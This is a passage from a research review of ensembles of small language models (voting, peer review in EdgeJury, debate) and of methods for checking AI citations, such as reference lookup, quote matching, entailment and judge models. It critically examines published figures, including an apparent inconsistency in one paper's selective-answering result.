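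Manrique and colleagues also report that models that were wrong on the same question picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. The paper gives no chance rate for its measure, so this figure is hard to compare with the one-third agreement expected from two models choosing at random among three wrong options. If the measure is the share of wrong models that chose the most popular wrong option, a question that only one model missed counts as perfect agreement.

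Manrique and colleagues tested only an equal vote, so their conclusion that no way of combining the models without an answer key can recover the correct answers the vote misses is too broad. The weighting method of Rozza and colleagues beat an equal vote by 14 points without an answer key. It might have helped with the Colombian questions, but it would have needed to gain more than 6 points to overtake the best model.

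Rozza and colleagues directly measured how often small models share mistakes. When two models from the same family were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 10.3 percentage points more often than independent errors would predict. For models from different families, the excess was 11.6 points. On the earlier set of 360 questions, the figures were 1.2 and 3.5 points respectively, so this measure depends heavily on the questions.

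These results differ from those of Bugaud, who found strong correlations within families of models that answer questions about pictures. In the Colombian test, models of similar ability also agreed with each other more than models from the same company did. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, agreed more with Gemini 3.1 Pro than with Claude Sonnet 4.5. That comparison counts shared right answers as well as shared mistakes, so accurate models will look alike whichever company made them. Still, picking one model from each family does not guarantee independent votes, so a developer needs to check how often the chosen models fail together on the kinds of questions the system will face.

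### EdgeJury: four models that review each other

*EdgeJury* (Kumar, 2026) reports a much larger gain than the other studies. The system has four members: two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, one Llama 3.2 3B and one Mistral 7B. It handles each question in four stages.

1. The four members answer at the same time, each with a different role. One gives a direct answer, one looks for exceptions and hidden assumptions, one explains step by step, and one gives practical advice.
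2. Each member reviews the answers, which carry the labels A to D instead of their writers' names. It scores them for accuracy, insight and clarity, flags problems such as a likely factual error, and copies out the parts worth keeping. The program turns the scores into rankings and adds them up, giving an answer more points the higher each reviewer placed it.
3. A "chairman", again Llama 3.1 8B, reads the question, the answers and a summary of the reviews, then writes the final answer.
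4. A further model call splits the final answer into claims and compares each with the four original answers. A claim is "consistent" if at least three of them support it and none contradicts it. A single contradiction makes it "contradicted", and anything else is "uncertain".

The labels from the last stage don't change the answer. They record only whether the models agree and don't reflect any check against sources. If all four models wrongly credited Saussure with the first ascent of Mont Blanc, the program would label the claim consistent. Kumar acknowledges that this stage cannot catch a mistake that all the models share.

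Kumar's main test was the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. He reports the median number of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per question for three of the systems.

| System | Right answers | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, one run | 62.8% | 500 |
| Vote of three different models | 67.8% | not given |
| Llama 3.1 8B, most common of five answers | 68.1% | 2,400 |
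| Llama 3.1 8B, one run with retrieval | 72.1% | not given |
| EdgeJury | 76.2% | 3,900 |

EdgeJury beat one run of Llama 3.1 8B by 13.4 points and five runs by 8.1. Kumar also tested the system with parts removed. Accuracy fell to 67.4 per cent without the chairman's synthesis and to 68.6 per cent without the reviews. Both are about the level of a plain vote, which suggests that the reviews help only if a model uses them to write a new answer. Without the four roles, accuracy fell to 71.4 per cent.

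EdgeJury used about 60 per cent more tokens than five runs of one model, so about eight runs would have been a fairer comparison. Going from three runs to five added only 1.7 points, so eight would probably not close the gap. But EdgeJury's token count may be understated. Its ten model calls supposedly write 900 tokens in total, an average of 90 each, although the single model writes 200 for one answer and four of the ten calls have to return a structured review. EdgeJury is also slower, taking a median of 8.4 seconds compared with 2.1 for one model.

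Retrieval alone produced more than two-thirds of the improvement. Llama 3.1 8B gained 9.3 points in a single run when given five passages, and Kumar had not tuned the search for this test. He did not try giving the passages to all four members of the ensemble.

Kumar treats Llama 3.1 8B as the strongest member of the group but gives no separate scores for Mistral 7B or Llama 3.2 3B. He also did not test a larger model as a baseline, so his results do not show what size of single model would match the group.

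Some of Kumar's other evidence is weaker than it looks. The claim that EdgeJury reduces invented facts by about 55 per cent is based on 50 wrong answers from each system. Nine of the single model's answers contained an invented fact, compared with four of EdgeJury's. EdgeJury also scored 61.5 per cent on a set of 200 tricky questions, compared with 41.5 for the single model, but Kumar wrote both the questions and the marking rules. On many of the questions, a model gains marks by noticing a false assumption or asking for missing context, which is what one of EdgeJury's four roles tells a model to do.

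The most puzzling result concerns selective answering, in which the system gives a plain answer only when every claim is "consistent" and otherwise adds a warning. Kumar reports that 85.4 per cent of questions passed this check, and that the answers to those questions were right 88.7 per cent of the time. Overall accuracy was 76.2 per cent. If *x* is the accuracy on the remaining 14.6 per cent of questions, then

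0.854 × 0.887 + 0.146 × *x* = 0.762

which gives *x* ≈ 0.03. The system would have been right on only about 4 of the remaining 119 questions. Guessing among five options would get about 24 of them right. TruthfulQA's wrong options are meant to be tempting, so a result below guessing is possible, but 3 per cent is hard to believe. The three figures may come from different sets of questions, or one of them may be wrong. Nobody should rely on the 88.7 per cent until someone has reproduced it.

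The next table compares the four main results for small models with the three baselines, as percentages of correct answers. Each row uses a different test, so only numbers in the same row can be compared.

| Study | Group | Best member, one run | One model, repeated runs | One larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, small pair on MATH | 79.5 | 75.5 | not tested | 82.3 |
| Rozza and colleagues | 76.9 | 75.0 | 75.3 | not tested |
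| Xiong and colleagues | 81.5 | 77.7 | not tested | 85.3 |
| Kumar | 76.2 | 62.8 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 68.1 | not tested |

In the two studies that included a larger model for comparison, the group of small models closed about half to three-fifths of the gap between its best member and the larger model.

### Does discussion add anything to voting?

EdgeJury's reviews are a form of discussion. The more common form is debate, in which each model answers, reads the other models' answers and may change its own. After a few rounds, the program takes a vote. Early experiments found that debate improved accuracy, but they did not show whether this was because the models corrected their answers after reading the others or just because there were more answers to vote on.

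There is a theoretical reason to doubt the value of the exchange itself. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, point to the argument of Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, that debate behaves like a martingale. A martingale is a quantity that moves up and down at random but whose expected next value is always its current one. In a simplified version of the argument, each model has a chance *p* of being right. After reading the other answers, it moves a fraction *w* of the way towards the share of them that are right. That share is also *p* on average, so

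expected new chance = (1 − *w*)*p* + *wp* = *p*

When models debate, on average they talk each other out of right answers as often as out of mistakes, so the discussion doesn't raise any member's expected accuracy. Voting can still improve on a single model, but discussion makes the members more alike, which leaves fewer independent votes to count. This assumes that right and wrong answers are equally persuasive. If right answers tend to come with better reasons, debate can help.

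Ferreira and colleagues compared debate with voting at a fixed budget of nine answers. Three copies of a model debated for three rounds, while the vote used nine independent answers from the same model. They tested 23 openly downloadable models with 0.6 to 109 billion parameters, so their averages include some large models. Each test had 100 questions.

| Test | One run | Debate | Vote among nine runs |
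|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate beat a single run by 3 to 7 points on every test except arithmetic, where the models were already close to their limit. But nine independent runs did just as well on three tests and better on CommonsenseQA. Debate also took 1.6 times as long and used 3.4 times as many tokens, mostly because the models reread each other's answers in every round.

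The simple martingale model does not fit these debates perfectly, because models that changed their answers corrected mistakes more often than they introduced them. In ten mixed teams, the first exchange raised accuracy from 84.6 to 87.2 per cent, and later rounds added nothing. Independent runs with the same amount of computation helped at least as much as reading other answers.

Debate did worse than voting even when the teams combined different models. In 80 teams of three different models, debate scored 88.4 per cent on average, while a vote among nine independent answers from the same three models scored 89.4. The difference is small but statistically clear, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.5 to 1.6 points. When the first-round majority was wrong, mixed teams overturned it 64 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for teams of identical copies.

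Ferreira and colleagues also found a technical fault that can make debate look worse than it is. The record of a long debate can, without warning, exceed the amount of text a model can read at once. Debate trailed independent runs by 1.8 points before they corrected for this, and the two were level afterwards. Small models that write out long chains of reasoning could easily run into the same problem.

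Wang and colleagues tested debate and two other forms of discussion on a group of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 27B and Mixtral 8×7B. On MATH, the three methods scored between 48.4 and 51.6 per cent, while the best member working alone scored 56.8 per cent. With three large models, including GPT-4o, the same methods beat the best member by up to 2 points. Wang and colleagues found that the smaller models tended to reinforce each other's wrong reasoning.

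Xiong and colleagues limited debate to disputed questions, which raised their small group's score from 80.3 to 81.1 per cent. This suggests that debate does less harm when the models don't revisit answers they already agree on. Their own method, in which the models never see each other's replies, reached 81.5 per cent with about a quarter fewer tokens. A more elaborate form of debate matched that score but used nearly four times as many tokens.

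EdgeJury's 8-point lead over voting therefore stands out. It may come from having members look for specific faults in each other's answers, rather than just read them, and having the chairman write a new answer that takes those faults into account. The evidence on roles is also mixed. Kumar found that roles helped by 4.8 points, while Ferreira and colleagues found that giving debating models distinct personas lowered accuracy, by as much as 7.3 points on CommonsenseQA when the personas were nearly identical. Ferreira's personas were deliberately eccentric, including a Zen master who speaks in riddles, whereas Kumar's roles describe useful ways of answering a question. The most informative next test would compare EdgeJury with a vote among its own members, with enough repeated runs for the vote to use as many tokens as EdgeJury.

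## How can a citation be checked?

A program can do most of the checking without a language model. It can count citations, look up sources and search a text for a quotation, using little compute and giving the same result every time. Deciding whether a text supports a claim is harder because it depends on meaning. That takes a person or a judge model, and both make mistakes. It makes sense to run the program first, because the person or judge model can then skip any citation it rejects.

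| Check | What the program does | Needs a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Find the claims | Cuts the answer into sentences and drops those with nothing to check | Only to decide which to drop |
| Does each claim have a citation? | Counts the citations | No |
| Does the source exist? | Looks up the passage number, link or title | Rarely, to tidy up messy references |
| Is the quote word for word? | Searches the source for it | No |
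| Does the text support the claim? | Compares their meaning | Yes |

The studies below almost always test citations from one model at a time rather than from an ensemble. They also score citations in different ways. Schreieder and colleagues found 300 measures in their review, so a citation score means little unless we know how the researchers calculated it.

### Finding the claims and their citations

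In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had fourteen language models answer 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes. Each model received sections of four American clinical guidelines and had to follow every claim with a word-for-word quote. To find the claims, a program first removes the citations, because punctuation inside a quote could make it split a sentence in the wrong place, and records their positions. It then splits the text into sentences by fixed rules and drops any shorter than 15 characters. Finally, a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, picks out the sentences that make a checkable clinical claim.

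This last step can change the results a lot. It kept at least 85 per cent of the sentences for thirteen of the models, but only 345 of 792 for Claude Haiku 4.5, partly because that model often put its evidence in the prose itself and left little else to check. Every later percentage for Claude Haiku 4.5 therefore describes less than half of what it wrote.

Treating a whole sentence as one claim is a compromise. "Balmat and Paccard reached the summit in 1786" includes two names and a year, and a citation has to support all of it. Long sentences need more evidence, so models that write them tend to score worse. In Claude Opus 5's answers, for example, the quotes fully supported 59 per cent of claims with fewer than 25 words but only 28 per cent with 35 or more. Splitting sentences into single facts would reduce this effect, but a model would have to do the splitting and could change the meaning.

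The program also needs a rule for how many preceding claims a citation covers. Zhang and colleagues let each citation cover the nearest *k* claims before it, but none before the previous citation. They mostly used *k* = 1. GPT-4.1 mini tended to put all its citations at the end of an answer, so its coverage was 50 per cent with *k* = 1 and 84 per cent with *k* = 3. Setting *k* = 1 is better for readers, who shouldn't have to guess which of five quotes belongs to which sentence.

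### Does the source exist?

If a model cites numbered passages, the program only has to compare each number with the list of passages. Links take slightly more work. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes a check that requests each page. If the server returns an error, the check looks for the address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. A saved copy means that the page once existed and has since gone offline. If there is no copy, the check counts the link as invented.

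This test can be wrong in both directions. The archive has not saved every page, so a dead link to a page that once existed can look invented. Some websites return an ordinary page for any address, which makes an invented link look real. Many academic publishers block automated requests, so Rao and colleagues do not count the usual "access forbidden" reply as a broken link. They call their estimates of invented links lower bounds, but the gaps in the archive raise those estimates.

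References recalled from memory are the hardest to look up, because a model may get a real title slightly wrong. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, searched for each reference in three databases of academic papers and gave the closest match a score from 0 to 100:

score = 60 × title overlap + 20 × author overlap + 20 × year agreement

Title overlap is the number of words that appear in both titles, divided by the number that appear in either. A score of 80 or more makes a match "confirmed", and a score from 65 to 79 makes it "probable".

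We can try this formula on the paper "WebGPT: Browser-assisted question-answering with human feedback", whose title has six words once punctuation is removed. If a model gives the right authors and year but shortens the title to "WebGPT", one word in six matches and the score is 10 + 20 + 20 = 50. The program would reject the reference, although any researcher would recognise it. If the model gives the full title and the right year but invents the authors, the score is 60 + 0 + 20 = 80, and the program would confirm the reference.

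The choice of threshold matters even more. Naser tested ten models, none known to be small, and collected 69,557 references on engineering, climate, medicine and AI.

| Threshold | Lowest failure rate | Highest failure rate | All references |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 11.4% (GPT-5 mini) | 56.8% (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 41.7% |
| 65 | 9.3% (GPT-5 mini) | 23.8% (Kimi K2.5) | 17.4% |

Naser's main results use the threshold of 80, but his check suggests that 65 is more accurate. He took 75 references from each group and had GPT-4.1 mini search the web for them. It found all 75 confirmed references, 71 of the 75 probable ones, and 8 of the 75 that scored below 65. Applying those rates to the whole collection suggests that about 17 per cent of the references were invented. This estimate depends on GPT-4.1 mini's judgement, because no person checked the sample.

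The failure rate for references recalled purely from memory is probably higher than the overall 41.7 per cent. At the threshold of 80, 55 per cent of references failed when the prompt asked for "seminal" papers and 74 per cent when it asked for recent ones. The overall rate may be lower because some prompts gave the models a list of real papers to choose from.

Naser also trained a classifier to predict, without looking references up, which ones would fail, using details such as the number of authors and the length of the journal's name. Given one reference that passed and one that failed, it ranked them correctly 88 per cent of the time, or 83 per cent when the references came from models it had not seen in training. But its training data counted every reference that scored below 80 as invented, and 58 per cent of those scored between 65 and 79. Nearly all the references he checked in that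 range were real. The classifier may therefore have learned to spot incomplete references as much as invented ones.

### How common are invented references?

Models that search the web still invent links. Rao and colleagues tested ten commercial systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 100 research questions. Between 5 and 18 per cent of the links did not work, and between 3 and 13 per cent did not appear in the archive, which suggests they were invented. Two of the systems were research agents, which run many searches and write long reports. Google's agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the highest rate of apparently invented links, at 13.3 per cent. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5 per cent, and most of its broken links led to pages that had once existed.

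Rao and colleagues then gave three models a link checker and let them correct their own answers. The share of broken links fell from 16.0 to 0.6 per cent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9 to 0.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The final figures are slightly inconsistent, since the paper also classes 1.8 per cent of GPT-5.1's links as probably invented, and an invented link should count as broken. The checker could not classify 10 to 20 per cent of the links, mostly because websites blocked it. When the researchers opened 600 of these links in a real browser, 89 per cent either worked or led to a page that existed but blocked access.

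GPT-5 nano, a lightweight hosted model, did much worse with the same tool. It called the checker but kept proposing links the checker had already flagged, for up to 14 rounds, and 7.5 per cent of its final links were still broken. With small models, it is therefore safer for the program to delete bad links. Neither method shows that a working link is relevant to the claim.

Invented references have also reached published research. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Most of the papers were preprints, which authors post online before journal review. They estimate that the four collections they studied gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. By August 2025, invented references made up 0.39 per cent of all references on arXiv, a large preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, and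 1.91 per cent on SSRN, which covers the social sciences and law.

A simple lookup can miss real references. In one study, a title search of two large databases failed to find 4.9 per cent of references. The researchers used GPT-4o mini to remove sources that were not academic papers, such as news articles, and then re-extracted badly parsed titles. This reduced the unmatched share to 1.54 per cent, so more than two-thirds of the references that failed the first search were false alarms. The researchers looked up the rest in Google Scholar.

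Some real references remained unmatched after all these steps, so Zhao and colleagues measured how many went unmatched before language models came into wide use and counted only the increase since then as invented. This gives a good estimate of the total but can't identify which references are invented. A developer can similarly estimate a checker's false-alarm rate by running it on reference lists that people compiled before 2022 and measuring the share it rejects.

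People often miss invented references too. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8 per cent of the invented references in papers submitted to arXiv got past its moderators. When they followed 2,241 biology preprints into journals, 85.3 per cent of the invented references remained in the published versions. Even an imperfect automatic lookup would probably have caught many of them.

None of Naser's models cited anything in 3,030 answers to prompts that told them not to cite papers. Naser concludes from this that models invent references only when someone asks for them, but the result shows only that these models followed the instruction.

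### Is the quote word for word?

If a model supplies a quote, a program can search the source for it. An exact search rejects many honest quotes, because the model may have changed a curly quotation mark to a straight one or left out a footnote number. Zhang and colleagues therefore accept three kinds of match:

- An exact match has the same characters in the same order as the source.
- A normalised match is the same once the program ignores capital letters, spacing, types of dash and quotation mark, and the guideline's own reference numbers.
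- An elided match has an ellipsis in the middle. Each piece must appear in the source in the original order, and at least two pieces must have ten or more characters.

The rule for ellipses has a loophole. Suppose a source reads, "Horace-Bénédict de Saussure offered a reward. Jacques Balmat reached the summit on 8 August 1786." A model could quote it as "Horace-Bénédict de Saussure … reached the summit on 8 August 1786". Both pieces are long enough and in the right order, so the quote would pass, although it credits the wrong man. A developer could ban ellipses and lose very little, since few of the models used them.

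DeepMind's GopherCite could write only quotes that occurred in the source, so there was no need to check whether a quote appeared there. Developers can restrict a small model in the same way if they run it themselves, because they control how it generates text. With a commercial model on someone else's server, they usually have to check the quotes afterwards.

A quote also shortens the next check, because the judge has to read just a sentence or two. But Schreieder and colleagues found that only 12 per cent of studies cite individual sentences, while 43 per cent cite whole documents and 40 per cent cite paragraphs.

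### Does the text support the claim?

The most common measures of support are citation recall and citation precision, which come from ALCE, a benchmark that Gao, Yen and colleagues published in 2023. Citation recall is the share of claims that the cited passages support when taken together. Citation precision is the share of citations that are relevant. A citation is irrelevant if it cannot support the claim on its own and removing it does not affect the support from the others. *CaLM* (Hsu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses both measures.

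In the Mont Blanc example, passage 1 records the climb and its date, and passage 2 describes Paccard as a doctor in Chamonix. A model might cite them in these ways:

| Claim | Passages cited | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paccard, a Chamonix doctor, reached the summit in 1786 | 1 and 2 | 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Paccard reached the summit in 1786 | 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 of 2 |
| Paccard, a Chamonix doctor, reached the summit in 1786 | 1 | 0 | 0 of 1 |

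In the first row, the two passages fully support the claim only together, so both are relevant. In the second, passage 1 is enough and passage 2 adds nothing. In the third, passage 1 supports the climb but not the profession, so the claim gets no credit for recall and the citation counts as irrelevant, even though it supports most of the claim. Averaged over the three claims, recall is 67 per cent and precision is 50 per cent.

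These measures require many separate judgements. For a claim with two citations, the checker must test both passages together and then each one alone. With three citations, it needs up to seven tests: all three together, each one alone and each pair. Hsu and colleagues note that this becomes a lot of work for long answers with many citations.

An entailment model is a common way to make each judgement. It takes two texts and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Here the cited passage is the first text and the claim is the second. Qian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCite*, use an entailment model to filter a model's answers in three steps:

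1. A language model answers the question from all the passages, with citations. The entailment model tests each statement against the passages it cites, and the program discards any that fail.
2. The language model goes through the passages one at a time and writes an answer from each useful one alone. The entailment model tests these statements too. The program adds the citations itself, since it already knows which passage each statement came from.
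3. The language model combines the surviving statements into a final answer, removes repetition and merges the citations.

Qian and colleagues tested five language models, four of them with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and report better citations and answers about as accurate as those from other methods. The design suits small models because they don't have to keep track of passage numbers. But the language model rewrites the text after the last entailment test, so a careful developer would run the test again on the final answer. Qian and colleagues also warn that entailment models perform poorly when it takes several sources together to support a claim, as in the first row of the table above.

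The alternative is a judge model with written instructions. Zhang and colleagues gave theirs only the question, one claim and its quotes. It had to decide whether the quotes fully supported, partially supported, did not support or contradicted the claim. They asked it three times and took the majority verdict. Unlike ALCE's measures, this method distinguishes a claim with one unsupported detail from a claim with no support.

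In most of the failures, the claim included a detail that was missing from the quote. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 advised a daily dose of aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but the quote gave only the dose and its purpose. Other claims made a recommendation stronger than the quote did, extended it to more patients, or presented a statistical link as a cause. Both people and models can easily miss some of these differences.

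### How well do judge models agree with people?

Researchers test a judge by comparing its labels with those people give to the same sample of claims. Simple percentage agreement can be misleading. Suppose a judge and a person each mark five of 100 claims as unsupported, but choose different claims. They agree on 90 per cent of the claims, yet the judge has missed every problem the person found.

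Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random while keeping their own totals for each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the example, chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so kappa is slightly below zero. If the judge and the person each marked 70 claims as supported and again agreed on 90 per cent, chance agreement would be 0.58 and kappa would be 0.76.

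Zhang and colleagues had two people label 70 claims without seeing the verdicts of the judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash. The judge agreed with each person (kappa 0.86 and 0.81) about as well as they agreed with each other (0.85). This is encouraging, but the sample is small and both labellers co-wrote the paper. The claims also came from clinical guidelines, which state their recommendations unusually clearly, so claims that cite court rulings or newspaper articles may be harder to judge.

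Different judge models agreed less well. DeepSeek V4 Flash had a kappa of 0.79 with GPT-5 mini and 0.65 with Grok 4.3. Replacing the DeepSeek judge with GPT-5 mini lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's share of fully supported claims from 73.5 to 67.6 per cent, while GPT-5.4's share hardly changed. A five-point difference between two models may therefore come from the choice of judge.

DeepSeek V4 Flash was both a judge and one of the fourteen models under test, so it might have favoured its own writing. It rated 60.5 per cent of its own claims as fully supported, compared with 55.6 per cent when GPT-5 mini was the judge. But it also scored the two Gemini models about six points higher than GPT-5 mini did, so the difference is not good evidence that it favours itself.

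### What happens when the checker is wrong?

Suppose that 70 of 100 claims are supported, and that a checker passes 90 per cent of supported claims and 20 per cent of unsupported ones. It passes 63 supported claims and 6 unsupported ones, or 69 in total. About 9 per cent of the claims that pass are unsupported, and the checker rejects 7 supported ones.

The total of 69 is very close to the true figure of 70, but only because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. The same checker is less accurate when more or fewer of the claims have support:

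| Supported claims, out of 100 | Claims that pass | Unsupported claims among those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 86.5 | 1 (1%) |
| 70 | 69 | 6 (9%) |
| 40 | 48 | 12 (25%) |

The checker makes good models look worse than they are and bad models look better. If *s* is the true share of supported claims, the share that passes is

*m* = 0.9*s* + 0.2(1 − *s*) = 0.2 + 0.7*s*

If a checker passes 90 per cent of supported claims and 20 per cent of unsupported ones, a true gap of 30 points between two models appears as a gap of 21. A developer who knows these rates can calculate the true share of supported claims as *s* = (*m* − 0.2) / 0.7, where *m* is the share that pass. For example, if 48 per cent of claims pass, the true share is 0.28 / 0.7, or 40 per cent. To estimate the rates, the developer needs a sample of claims that people have labelled, including enough unsupported ones. The correction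 works for the overall score but doesn't identify which of the claims that passed are unsupported.

The checker's mistakes add up when an answer contains several claims. If an answer has five supported claims and the mistakes are independent, the chance that all five pass is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. A program that rejects an answer whenever one claim fails would discard 41 per cent of such answers. It would also accept 13 per cent of answers with four supported claims and one unsupported one. Removing only the claims that fail discards less, as long as the answer still makes sense without them.

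### The claim funnel

Zhang and colleagues combine the checks in what they call a claim funnel. They start with all the claims a model makes and count how many remain after each check. Suppose a model makes 100 claims. If 90 have a citation, 85 of those have a quote that appears in the source, and 51 of those have quotes that fully support them, then the certified claim rate, the share of claims that pass every check, is 51 per cent. Across the fourteen models, this rate ranged from 13 to 78 per cent.

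The certified claim rate is harder to inflate than the share of quoted claims with full support, which is 60 per cent in this example (51 out of 85). A model could raise that share by quoting evidence only for its easiest claims, but its certified claim rate would then fall. Developers can also use the funnel to decide what to fix. If many claims are lost at the citation step, the model needs clearer instructions or more training. If many are lost at the support step, the quotes are usually too short or the claims go beyond them.

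To distinguish these last two problems, Zhang and colleagues looked at claims that were only partially supported because a detail was missing. They had the judge search for that detail in the guideline sections the model had received. The supported claim rate also counts the claims for which the judge found enough evidence. A program could use the same search to replace a poor quote instead of deleting a good claim. The new quote would help the reader check the claim but would not show that the model had relied on that passage.

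A certified claim can still be false if the source is wrong or out of date.

### Can small models do the checking?

An ensemble of small models loses much of its cost advantage if it needs a large model as a judge. *Hallucination Detection with Small Language Models* (Cheung, 2025) used two small models as judges, Qwen2 with 1.5 billion parameters and MiniCPM with 2.4 billion. A program splits an answer into sentences and prompts each model to judge whether a sentence is correct, given the question and the retrieved text. The program then reads the probability that the model's first word is "yes" instead of waiting for a written verdict.

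Some models give high probabilities to almost everything, so the program adjusts each model's scores by their usual average and spread. It then averages the two models' scores for each sentence and combines the sentences with a harmonic mean, which gives low scores extra weight. Two sentences with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a harmonic mean of 0.18, so one low-scoring sentence can greatly lower an answer's score. But the adjusted scores centre on zero, and a harmonic mean works only with positive numbers, so the program has to alter many of them first.

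Cheung tested the method on just over 100 questions about a retailer's employee handbook, each with a correct, a partly correct and a wrong answer. The models easily distinguished correct answers from wrong ones. Partly correct answers, such as one with the right opening hours but the wrong days, were much harder to distinguish from correct ones. On this harder task, the pair of small models reached an F1 score of 0.81. F1 combines the share of accepted answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that the checker accepts. The pair's score was about 11 per cent higher than ChatGPT's when asked for a yes or no, and higher than either small model's alone.

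The F1 of 0.81 is less impressive than it sounds, because half the answers in the test were correct and a checker that accepted everything would score 0.67. Cheung also chose the pass mark that gave the best F1 on those same answers, which inflates the score. The handbook and the questions both came from one company. His experiment suggests that two small checkers are better than one, but a developer would need to test them on other documents.

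CaLM, the method of Hsu and colleagues, checks citations by comparing two models' answers instead of having the small model judge the citations directly. A large model answers the question and cites some of the retrieved passages. A smaller model then answers the same question with only the cited passages in its input. If the two answers are similar enough, the program accepts the large model's answer. Otherwise it keeps the parts on which the answers agree, adds new passages and has the large model try again, up to four times in total.

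In the Mont Blanc example, this could catch member C's bad citation, because the small model could not learn from passage 2 who reached the summit. The small model might still know the answer from its training, so Hsu and colleagues prefer smaller models as checkers, because they remember fewer facts and depend more on the text in front of them. In their tests, more relevant passages usually improved the answers of smaller models more than those of larger models in the same family.

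The next table shows how the size of the checker affected results on QAMPARI, a set of questions that each have several correct answers. The scores average the precision and recall of the answers and of the citations. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Google's text-unicorn, both now several generations old, wrote the main answers.

| Checker | GPT-3.5 Turbo | text-unicorn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8 | 24.6 |
| Tulu 2, 7 billion parameters | 22.8 | 26.7 |
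| Tulu 2, 13 billion parameters | 23.7 | 27.5 |
| Tulu 2, 70 billion parameters | 22.9 | 26.4 |
| The main model itself | 22.0 | 27.2 |

The 7-billion-parameter checker did about as well as the one ten times its size. Part of the gain comes from the extra attempts and new passages rather than from checking citations. When the 13-billion-parameter checker received all the passages instead of only the cited ones, text-unicorn scored 25.6, a gain of 1.0 points, compared with 2.9 for the full method. Limiting the checker to the cited passages therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement.

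CaLM's weakest part is how it compares answers. It uses ROUGE-2, which measures how many pairs of neighbouring words two texts share, and accepts an answer if the score is above a threshold such as 0.5. "Balmat and Paccard climbed Mont Blanc in 1786" and the same sentence with 1787 share six of their seven word pairs and score 0.86, so the program would accept the wrong year. "Paccard and his guide Balmat made the ascent in 1786" agrees with the first sentence but shares only "in 1786" with it and scores 0.13, so the program would reject it. For names and dates, a program can avoid this problem by extracting the short answers and comparing them directly, which it already has to do for a vote.

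## How well do small models cite?

Small models often fail to use a passage that contains the answer, although the worst published figures overstate the problem. Researchers know much less about whether small models cite correctly, because the most detailed test covers commercial models, none of them known to be small. Training can greatly improve how well a small model uses evidence, but few researchers have checked whether its citations improve too.

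Using a passage and citing it are separate abilities. In the Mont Blanc example, member E took the right answer from passage 1 but cited the wrong passage number, while member B cited the right number without using the passage. The experiments below test one model at a time, not an ensemble.

### Using a supplied passage

In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) tested SmolLM2 360M and three versions of Qwen2.5, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Half of the 1,000 questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, and half from HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from at least two sources. Each model first answered without passages, to show which questions it could already answer. It then answered with passages from an ordinary search, and once more with a passage containing the correct answer placed first. Pandey found such a passage for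 756 of the questions and based the main results on those.

| Model | Couldn't answer alone: right with the answer in a passage | Could answer alone: wrong after an ordinary search | Could answer alone: wrong with the answer in a passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 10.0% | 64.0% | 57.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 12.8% | 53.6% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.6% | 51.2% | 41.6% |

The four models failed on 85 to 100 per cent of the questions they couldn't answer alone, even when the passages contained the answer. With passages, the Qwen models also got wrong 42 to 64 per cent of the questions they had previously answered correctly. SmolLM2 360M got every question wrong once it had passages, but it had answered only 11 correctly without them.

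These figures sound worse than their combined effect. The 7B model could answer 18.5 per cent of the questions alone. With a passage containing the answer, its overall accuracy was

0.185 × 58.4% + 0.815 × 14.6% = 22.7%

It and the 1.5B model each gained about 4 points, while the 3B model gained about 5. With ordinary search results, all three lost 2 to 3 points. Pandey concludes that retrieval usually harms models of this size, but it helped them a little when the search found the answer.

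Part of the 42 to 64 per cent loss may also come from ordinary instability in the model's answers. Pandey counted a question as one the model could answer if it replied correctly once, so accuracy on those questions starts at 100 per cent and any change to the prompt can only lower it. A control with a reworded prompt and no passages would show how much of the loss the passages cause.

### Why are the failure rates so high?

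The main reason is probably the choice of passages. Pandey counted a passage as containing the answer if it included the answer's words. By that test, passage 2 in the Mont Blanc example would count for the question "Which doctor first climbed Mont Blanc?" because it contains Paccard's name, even though it doesn't mention the climb.

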